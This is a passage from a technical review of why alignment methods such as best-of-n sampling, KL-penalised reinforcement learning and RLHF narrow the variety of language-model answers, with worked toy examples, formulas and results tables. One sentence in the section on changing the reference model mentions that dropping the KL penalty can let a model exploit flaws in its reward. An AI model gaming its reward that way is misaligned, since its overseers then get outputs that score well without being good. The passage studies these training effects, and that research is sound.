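Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible responses is finite. Ties help show why. If each draw is given a random number to break ties, every draw has its own rank, and the formula is exact for the pair of response and number. But the user reads only the response, and ignoring the number can only lower the divergence. Two copies of the same response also tie, so the formula is too high even for the reward model in the table.

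The formula greatly overstates the change for a checker that only returns right or wrong. With the perfect checker, the true divergence never exceeds log(1/0.52), or 0.65, because best-of-n can do no more than remove W, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that n draws almost never include the same one twice, as with long texts and a reward model that rarely gives ties.

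### Is best-of-n equivalent to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also meant to raise the reward without moving far from the reference model. Its exact optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that best-of-n approaches this optimum as responses get longer. Their proof assumes that each token is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens, neither of which is true of real language models.

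For responses of m tokens and a KL budget of δ per token, the theorem sets n = exp(mδ) and shows that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The total divergence can still grow, for example as √m. The required n also soon becomes impossibly large. With a budget of 0.1 per token, it is about 22,000 for a 100-token response and about 5 × 10²¹ for a 500-token one.

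Numerical tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the best-of-n distribution can be close to the exact optimum under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the total divergence between the two was at most 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5. Both the tests and the theorem use the exact optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

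With a perfect checker, best-of-n matches ideal reinforcement learning exactly at any n, because both methods multiply the probability of every correct response by one factor and of every wrong response by another. In the toy example, best-of-4 is the optimum for β = 0.36. So best-of-n has no built-in advantage over ideal reinforcement learning at keeping B and C.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is exactly optimal for a different reward from the one used to rank the responses. This reward is roughly log F(y), the logarithm of the response's percentile rank, with β = 1/(n − 1). It rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the top. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad responses than to distinguish good ones from the very best, although a large enough n still concentrates the answers at the top.

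### Soft selection

Plain best-of-n uses only the ranking of candidates by reward, so it can move far from the original model for a small gain in reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead picks candidate i at random with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its reward. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives a uniformly random choice. As n grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with penalty weight β = λ.

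In an example from the same paper, three outcomes have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Plain best-of-10 returns the middle outcome 54% of the time because it outranks the most common one, even though its reward is only slightly higher. Best-of-10 has an average reward of 0.42 at a KL divergence of 1.23. The optimal distribution reaches the same average reward at a divergence of 0.76 by moving probability mainly to the third outcome.

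Soft selection also protects variety when scores are nearly equal. Suppose C scores 1.00, A 0.99, B 0.98 and W zero, and λ is 0.25. With many candidates, soft selection lowers the odds of A against C only from 20 to 19.2, while plain best-of-n would return C almost every time.

The KL divergence between soft best-of-n and its target distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In *ExpBoN*, Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) make it shrink exponentially with n by changing the type of random noise used to choose an answer. On the three-outcome example with n = 10 and λ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.0004 with their method and 0.006 with the original. Both are already small, and Liu and colleagues warn that faster convergence may not help if the scorer is badly wrong, since the target is then wrong too.

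### When the scorer makes mistakes

With an imperfect scorer, more candidates can make the answer worse. Suppose we change the toy policy by moving 0.001 of probability from W to H, a wrong response that the scorer rates above every correct one, and that the scorer is otherwise perfect. The accuracy of best-of-n rises from 0.52 with one draw to 0.98 with 16, then falls to 0.37 with 1,000, because by then H is usually among the candidates. As n grows further, nearly every returned answer is H, so variety vanishes as well. If correct responses score 1, W scores 0 and H scores 1.2, the accuracy of soft best-of-n with λ = 0.25 levels off at 0.98.

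Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested this with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and prompts from Attaq, a dataset for exposing unsafe behaviour. They selected responses with either a strong or a weak reward model and used a separate language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the drop. Their mathematical case for soft selection is less conclusive than this experiment, because it shows only that, under certain conditions, soft best-of-n has a smaller upper bound on lost reward than plain best-of-n, not that the actual loss is smaller.

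A simpler remedy is to choose n carefully. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats a single draw from the original model. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure if the scorer usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal when success is measured by average true reward. Sriraman and Block's proof doesn't make a large n safe. In the example with H, the scorer misranks fewer than two pairs in a thousand, yet best-of-1,000 fails most of the time.

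A very large n also adds little to the win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate can't exceed n/(n + 1), so going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the limit from 80% to 94%, but going from 16 to 64 raises it only to 98%.

Scorers can also fail by giving too many ties. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four candidates has a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four the top score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is only 0.74. Choosing randomly among tied candidates keeps the model's original variety, which in this example includes weaker answers.

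Finer scores can help when quality comes in degrees. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), human experts graded 464 proofs by OpenAI's o3 model, 16 for each of 29 problems. An automatic grader with a fine scale selected proofs almost as good as the best available, while graders that only returned right or wrong did much worse. But a fine scale would also favour one of several equally valid methods if the grader scored that method's style even slightly higher.

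### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. The program draws n responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. It works when correct responses agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

If A, B and C are three methods that lead to the same number, the correct answer has a probability of 0.52 and the wrong answer, W, has 0.48. A vote among 101 responses picks the correct answer only about 66% of the time, whereas best-of-4 with a perfect checker succeeds 95% of the time. But if A, B and C are different valid answers, such as three colourings of a graph, they split the vote. W is then the most common answer, and a vote among more responses is more likely to pick it.

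Voting can also remove variety when it picks a correct answer. In the version of the toy policy with 48 different wrong responses, each with probability 0.01, a large vote almost always returns A and rarely returns B or C, even though they are also correct. When the methods share a final answer, the program can keep the 20:5:1 odds by showing the user a random response from the winning group.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) combines voting with a reward model. It groups responses by final answer and scores each group by its size and total reward, so a single response with a mistakenly high score is less likely to win than under best-of-n. The method needs answers that a program can match, so it suits arithmetic better than story writing.

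### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n takes about n times as much compute as generating a single response. BOND, which Sessa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to produce the same distribution of answers while generating only one response. How much variety the trained model retains depends partly on how the training measures its distance from that distribution.

Forward KL averages over the answers that best-of-n returns. It is mode-covering because it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to one of those answers. Minimising it amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own answers. It is mode-seeking because it penalises answers that best-of-n would rarely return, but lets the model miss some that best-of-n would return. BOND uses a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence.

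If the model can match the target exactly, all three have the same minimum, so the choice among them matters only when it can't. The table compares two imperfect models with best-of-4 under a perfect checker.

| | A | B | C | W | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 target | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
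| Narrow model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The broad model keeps B and C but is wrong a quarter of the time, while the narrow model is 99% accurate but almost never uses two of the methods. The broad model scores better on forward KL, and the narrow model scores better on reverse KL. With an equal mix of the two measures, the broad model scores better here, though other numbers could reverse that.

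Sessa and colleagues compared the three objectives on XSum, a news summarisation task, with n = 8. The equal mix reduced both divergences and raised the reward rank of the summaries about as much as reverse KL did, while forward KL raised it less. This suggests that a mixed objective can keep more of the target's range without giving up much reward. However, the divergences measure closeness to the best-of-n distribution, not how many different summaries the model could write.

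BOND also avoids a large n by training in rounds. Applying best-of-2 to the output of best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. If the scorer gives some correct methods higher scores than others, each round moves more probability to the highest-scoring one. A mode-covering objective can't prevent this, because the target itself narrows with each round.

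### Measured variety

Few studies have directly measured variety in the answers that best-of-n returns. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), Verma, Phan and Trivedi used best-of-n to repair damage from watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that identify machine-written text. As a small check on variety, they measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, across all the responses in their test set.

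Verma and colleagues tested best-of-2 with two watermarking schemes. Under both, it raised the ratio by about 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 4% to 6% for Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. They conclude that selection preserves variety across the dataset, and they suggest that users experience this variety. But the ratio pools responses to different prompts, so it would stay high even if a model gave the same answer every time someone asked the same question. The ratio also depends on response length, and n = 2 is the weakest possible selection.

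They also state that best-of-n reduces variety among the candidates for a single prompt "by definition". Selection reduces the number of answers the user sees from n to one, but it doesn't change how varied the candidates are. To measure the effect on one prompt, a researcher would have to repeat best-of-n many times and compare the variety of the returned answers with that of the same number of single draws.

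## Why does reinforcement learning concentrate on a few answers?

With a perfect checker and a KL penalty, perfectly optimised reinforcement learning would keep A, B and C at their original odds of 20:5:1, just as best-of-n does. Something else must explain a trained model that uses only A. There are three candidates:

- the target, which is the distribution that scores highest on the training objective
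- the divergence, which determines where a model settles if it can't match the target
- the path, which is the series of updates that training actually makes

The distinction matters in practice, because changing the target won't help much if the updates are at fault.

### The target

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Writing r as β log exp(r/β) lets the two sums combine:

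J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G)

The KL divergence is zero when π equals G and positive otherwise, so G is the unique optimum. Z also cancels when one compares two responses:

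G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument about the target on this ratio. If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so their odds are the same as in the reference model for any value of β. If their rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the difference. The table shows both cases for the toy policy. The last row uses a remedy described below.

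| Target | A | B | C | W | Odds of A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.480 | 20 |
| Equal rewards, β = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.171 | 0.034 | 0.111 | 20 |
| Equal rewards, β = 0.05 | 0.769 | 0.192 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 20 |
| C earns 0.9, β = 0.05 | 0.796 | 0.199 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 148 |
| Rescaled rewards, β = 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues note that β, the weight on the KL penalty, is often as low as 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a weak penalty puts nearly all of the target distribution's probability on the top-scoring responses. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus still concentrates probability this way, because the odds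 still depend exponentially on the reward gap.

A higher reward can also compensate for a low starting probability. In one of their simulations, the more familiar of two good answers earns a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one earns 1.0. The formula predicts that the familiar answer is more likely under the target when β is above about 0.132, and the less familiar one is more likely when β is below it. The simulated policies matched this prediction, with the familiar answer more likely at β = 0.15 and the less familiar one more likely at β = 0.10.

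The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits reward models better than checkers. When A, B and C all receive a reward of 1, the target keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. Pairwise correct-mode diversity stays at 0.37, and expected coverage in eight draws rises from 0.57 to 0.70 because the model no longer produces W. The target therefore explains why reinforcement learning doesn't make C more common relative to A, but not why a model would lose a method that its reference model used.

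*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes how, as β approaches zero, the same target becomes the reference model with every wrong response removed and the probabilities of the correct ones rescaled. The paper also shows that β is hard to interpret unless we know how accurate the reference model is. A target with 90% accuracy requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

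*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every response that has one under the reference model. The proof is correct, but a non-zero probability can still be negligible. If C earns 0.9 and β is 0.001, the target makes C about 5 × 10^44 times less likely than A, so C would never be sampled in practice.

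### Changing the rewards to change the target

The odds formula also gives the rewards that would make all good responses equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues use it in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. For each batch of rollouts, the program takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, called the anchor z. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

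r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. In the toy example with β = 0.05, A is the anchor and its reward stays at 1, while B receives 1.07 and C receives 1.15. The bonuses for B and C exactly cancel the reference model's preference for A.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a simple task. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to choose 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer if the format was right. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often and still learned the format.

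The result supports the remedy more than the explanation. Both answers earned the same reward, so the ordinary target would have kept the model's original odds between them, which doesn't account for complete collapse. Most of the collapsed runs chose 1, which the model had preferred before training, but apparently some chose 2. The target never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so something in the training path probably led those runs to 2.

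They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a reward model and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. A different reward model scored the quality of these responses. To count the distinct responses, they used a classifier that groups those that are functionally the same. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct responses out of 10 | Embedding diversity |
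|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error on each count of distinct responses is about 0.25, so the forward version of MARA has a modest but fairly credible lead over RLOO, while the reverse version's lead could easily be due to chance. Neither version restored the embedding diversity that training removed. GRPO and RLOO barely reduced the number of distinct responses, so there was little collapse on this task for MARA to correct.

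The third test used a model that writes molecules as text and rewarded it for molecules that bind to a protein and can be synthesised. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm, REINVENT. On a harder version that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, the averages were 5,635 and 5,433. MARA did no better than REINVENT on a measure of larger structural differences. With another setting, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT on the harder version.

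MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses, so a method that can be worded in more ways gets more total probability. If method A has 1,000 correct wordings and method C has ten, a uniform distribution over correct responses favours A by 100 to 1. For long responses, the bonus may mostly reflect wording. If the tokens in one 1,000-token solution are on average 10% less probable than those in another, the whole solution is less probable by a factor of about e^105. The resulting bonus is about 0.1 at β = 0.001 but over 3 at β = 0.03, about three times the reward for a correct answer.

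Changing the reference model also changes the target. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but it reshapes the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let p be the target and q the model. The two directions of the KL divergence are

forward KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

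reverse KL = Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)]

*MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the target includes, and reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to something the target excludes.

Suppose the target is an equal mix of two bell curves, centered at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can only represent one bell curve. The model can spread over both peaks, which puts its highest point at 0, where the target has almost no probability. Or it can fit one peak and leave out the other.

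| | Wide curve over both peaks | Narrow curve on one peak |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is lower for the wide curve and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one, but the choice between them matters only because the model can't match the target, as with BOND. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a similar example, then repeated it with a model that had a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. Minimising either divergence then recovered both peaks.

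Two recent papers nevertheless attribute the loss of variety in RLVR to reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to its "mode-seeking behavior", which reinforces the first high-reward response found. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and proposes other divergences. Training may plausibly reinforce whatever the model finds first, but this doesn't change the minimum of the reverse KL. That minimum is still G, which keeps B and C when their rewards equal A's.

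Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one doesn't guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form:

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal rewards, A, B and C again keep their odds of 20:5:1. If C earns 0.9 and β is 0.05, the odds of A to C rise to about 97, compared with 148 under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001 they are about 4,000, which is far milder than the reverse penalty's 5 × 10^44 but still makes C very rare.

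The paper also proves that, unlike supervised fine-tuning on samples from G, training with this penalty doesn't generally minimise a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Some later methods try to approximate this fine-tuning.

The case against reverse KL is stronger if language models can't represent their targets. Dymetman tests this with three-token sequences made from the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't check whether the last symbol matches the first.

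Dymetman trained this model with a reverse-KL penalty of varying strength β, starting from a reference model with 35% accuracy. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 and below, it put nearly all of it on 000. The best fit by forward KL, which is mode-covering, stayed much closer to the ideal distribution over all nine correct sequences. However, it preserved variety mainly by giving probability to wrong answers, and its accuracy was only 39%.

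A fully accurate model of this kind can produce at most three of the nine sequences, because each middle symbol must lead to one fixed last symbol and so can appear in only one correct sequence. The further drop from three to one is avoidable. A model that spreads its probability over 000, 111 and 222 is just as accurate as one that always produces 000, and it can stay closer to the reference model, so it scores higher on the objective. Gradient ascent must therefore have missed the best available solution, and the final collapse to one sequence depended on the path it took.

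It is also unclear how closely real language models resemble this example. A transformer can look back at the first symbol, so it would handle this rule easily. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple checkers produce targets that no standard language model can match, but these proofs don't show that ordinary maths problems produce such targets.

### How updates favour the most common answer

The target describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. To see what a single update does, suppose each response i has its own adjustable score zᵢ, called a logit, and the model's probabilities are

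pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

This formula is the softmax. Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ and takes probability from every other response in proportion to its current share. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, r̄ = Σ pₖ rₖ, and its gradient is

∂r̄/∂zᵢ = pᵢ rᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖ rₖ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute collapse to the factor pᵢ. This factor appears because the model learns from its own samples, so a response that comes up more often gets more updates.

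In the toy policy, the average reward is 0.52, so each correct response is 0.48 above average. The gradient is 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 for A, 0.048 for B, 0.0096 for C and −0.2496 for W. The logits of all three correct responses rise, but A's rises 20 times as fast as C's. One step of size 1 raises the odds of A to C from 20 to 24, and the larger gap makes the next step more uneven. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, but this multiplies all the updates for a prompt by the same number, so the ratio between A's update and C's stays the same.

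The next table shows the result of following this gradient exactly, in very small steps, with no sampling noise and no KL penalty. For comparison, the last row shows the target of KL-penalised training, with β chosen to give the same accuracy.

| | A | B | C | W | Odds of A to C | Pairwise correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.48 | 20 | 0.37 |
| At 90% accuracy | 0.80 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 54 | 0.20 |
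| At 99% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 176 | 0.08 |
| KL-penalised target, 99% accuracy | 0.76 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.37 |

At 99% accuracy, B is a third as common as at the start and C about a quarter as common, even though both are correct. The drift slows as errors disappear, because rᵢ − r̄ approaches zero for every correct response. With no errors left, the gradient is zero, so further training doesn't make B and C more common again.

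With a KL penalty, the optimum of the objective keeps the original odds, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call the collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. However, a weak penalty has little influence during training before the optimum is reached. At the 99% point in the table, with β = 0.001, the penalty's pull back towards the original odds is about 70 times weaker than the reward's push towards A. This may help explain why GX-Chen and colleagues saw models collapse onto a single number despite a KL penalty.

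Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. Dymetman notes that some researchers recommend dropping it because they consider it too restrictive for long reasoning. Without the penalty, all policies that are always correct get the same score, including one that uses only method A and one that uses all three methods equally often. Which of these policies the model reaches depends only on the path it takes during training.

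Real training also estimates the gradient from a small group of rollouts instead of computing it exactly. With eight rollouts, C is absent from 85% of groups at the start. In those groups, C's logit gets no direct increase, while A's usually does. If C's probability falls to 0.001, it appears in fewer than one group in a hundred. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) calls this loss irreversible once a method's probability is far below one divided by the group size. "Very slow to reverse" would be more accurate, because a lucky sample can still raise the method's probability, as can training on other problems in a real model.

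Chance can create a favourite among answers that start out equally likely. If three correct methods are equally likely and all eight rollouts are correct, the methods can't all appear equally often, because eight isn't divisible by three. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, using GRPO without a KL penalty. An output that started ahead took over, and when all three started equal, the winner was whichever happened to be sampled more often early on.

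*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives noise a larger role. In its analysis, GRPO has no average preference among correct solutions, but random differences between batches make the model drift until it settles on a few. GRPO would have no such preference if the average update raised the log-probability of every correct response equally, leaving their relative odds unchanged. In the softmax calculation, the average update already favours A. Neither account describes a real language model exactly, because its responses share weights and an update to one solution also changes similar ones. Both predict that a model can lose correct methods without being rewarded for losing them.

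Penalising wrong answers contributes less to the concentration. *Anchored Policy Optimization* argues that the penalty also strengthens the dominant approach. Removing W from the toy policy raises A by 0.37 and C by only 0.018, but the odds of A over C stay at 20 to 1. In this model, the extra concentration comes from the unequal increases among correct answers.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

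Sinha and colleagues propose a direct correction: divide each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Their method, inverse probability scaling, treats this probability as a fixed number when calculating the gradient, which becomes

rᵢ − pᵢ R

where R is the sum of the rewards over all possible outcomes. In the toy example R is 3, so the gradient is −0.20 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.94 for C and −1.44 for W. The updates now favour the rarer correct answers and push A down slightly. They stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which gives A, B and C a third each and W nothing.

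In practice, the program estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the group. Suppose eight rollouts contain A three times, B once and W four times. Each A then gets a reward of 8/3 and the B gets 8, so A and B each total 8. C still gets nothing because it didn't appear. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extremely large rewards.

They tested this version of GRPO, called IPS-GRPO, with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the same evidence and a program can list them all. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found, averaged over five runs. FlowRL trains a model to match a distribution based on rewards.

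| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit partial data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These differences in solution coverage are large, and they are the best evidence here that changing the updates can preserve several correct answers. They don't show how much variety GRPO removed, because the comparison doesn't include the model before training. The results depend heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, coverage ranged from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of 16, and the reported result was the best of the 15 combinations of settings tested.

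On molecule design, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 high-reward molecules and REINVENT found 5,695. When the task was restricted to one type of reaction, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. REINVENT may never have learned the restricted task properly, so that gap is probably weak evidence of mode collapse. In the similar test by GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT found more than 5,000, though with a different protein and twice as many evaluations.

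The method works only if a program can recognise when two responses have the same outcome. If the program treats every differently worded solution as a separate outcome, each one has the same share of the group and the correction has no effect. If it compares only the final answers to a maths problem, all correct solutions count as one outcome, and the correction can't distinguish between different ways of solving the problem.

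Partial rewards can also leave wrong responses with much of the probability, because the final distribution is proportional to reward. If each of the 48 wrong responses in the other version of the toy policy received a reward of 0.1, together they would have 62% of the final probability.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect on reasoning paths with a small grid experiment. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only seven to the other. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, then stopped reaching the one with fewer routes. A policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept reaching both about equally often, but it still came to use only a few of the routes to each.

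## Do models trained on human preferences repeat themselves?

Reward models rarely give two answers the same score, so preference training should in theory narrow a model's answers more than training with a right-or-wrong checker does. Users of early instruction-following models noticed this kind of narrowing before researchers had measured it carefully. Many blamed RLHF, though OpenAI had trained the best-known early model with this problem another way.

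### An early example and its correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base GPT-3 model, davinci, with an instruction-following version, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to the question. It often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. If someone edited the reply partway through, the model's continuation usually drifted back to the same ending.

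The two versions also differed when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. The most likely answer from text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. Raising the temperature didn't help much. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the replies about bugs barely changed at a temperature of 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9.

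The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but the post now opens with a correction saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI instead fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score, 7 out of 7. This method uses human judgments without reinforcement learning and is similar to training a model to imitate best-of-n. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

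Concern about RLHF continued after the correction. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 review by Casper, Davies and colleagues, listed mode collapse as one of the method's problems. Researchers still lacked an experiment that applied different training methods to the same model.

### The first controlled comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and used it both to train the fine-tuned model further with RLHF and to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model before RLHF.

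The study measured variety per input and across inputs. The per-input measure compared 16 summaries of the same post, for each of 500 posts. The across-input measure compared one summary from each of the 500 posts. A model that writes everything in one style would score low on the across-input measure, even though the posts are about different things.

When summarizing the same input repeatedly, the RLHF model was much less varied than the fine-tuned model, both in its n-grams (corrected for length) and in embedding distance. The models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other. Across different inputs, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied. Best-of-16 was at least as varied across inputs as the fine-tuned model on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain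 the RLHF model's more uniform style. Kirk and colleagues did not measure best-of-16 on repeated answers to the same input, so their results don't show whether it reduces variety there as much as RLHF does.

Raising the KL penalty reduced both per-input variety and the quality of the summaries. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied model it started from. It suggests that the path of training affected the outcome, as well as the training objective.

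The finding also rests on limited evidence. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. They also did not compare either model with the original base model, so the experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning but does not measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. A later controlled study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs.

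### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to four fine-tuned versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe that combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the fine-tuned versions favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the fine-tuned versions were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference. In text-davinci-002, by contrast, the favourite numbers had seemed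 mostly unrelated to the base model's.

When asked for ten numbers in one response, the fine-tuned versions spread their choices more evenly, but only by avoiding repeats. Ten random integers from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and three repeats are the most common result. The base model's lists also had three repeats most often, while every fine-tuned version most often produced lists with none.

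Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek, with seven hiding places, against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
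|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

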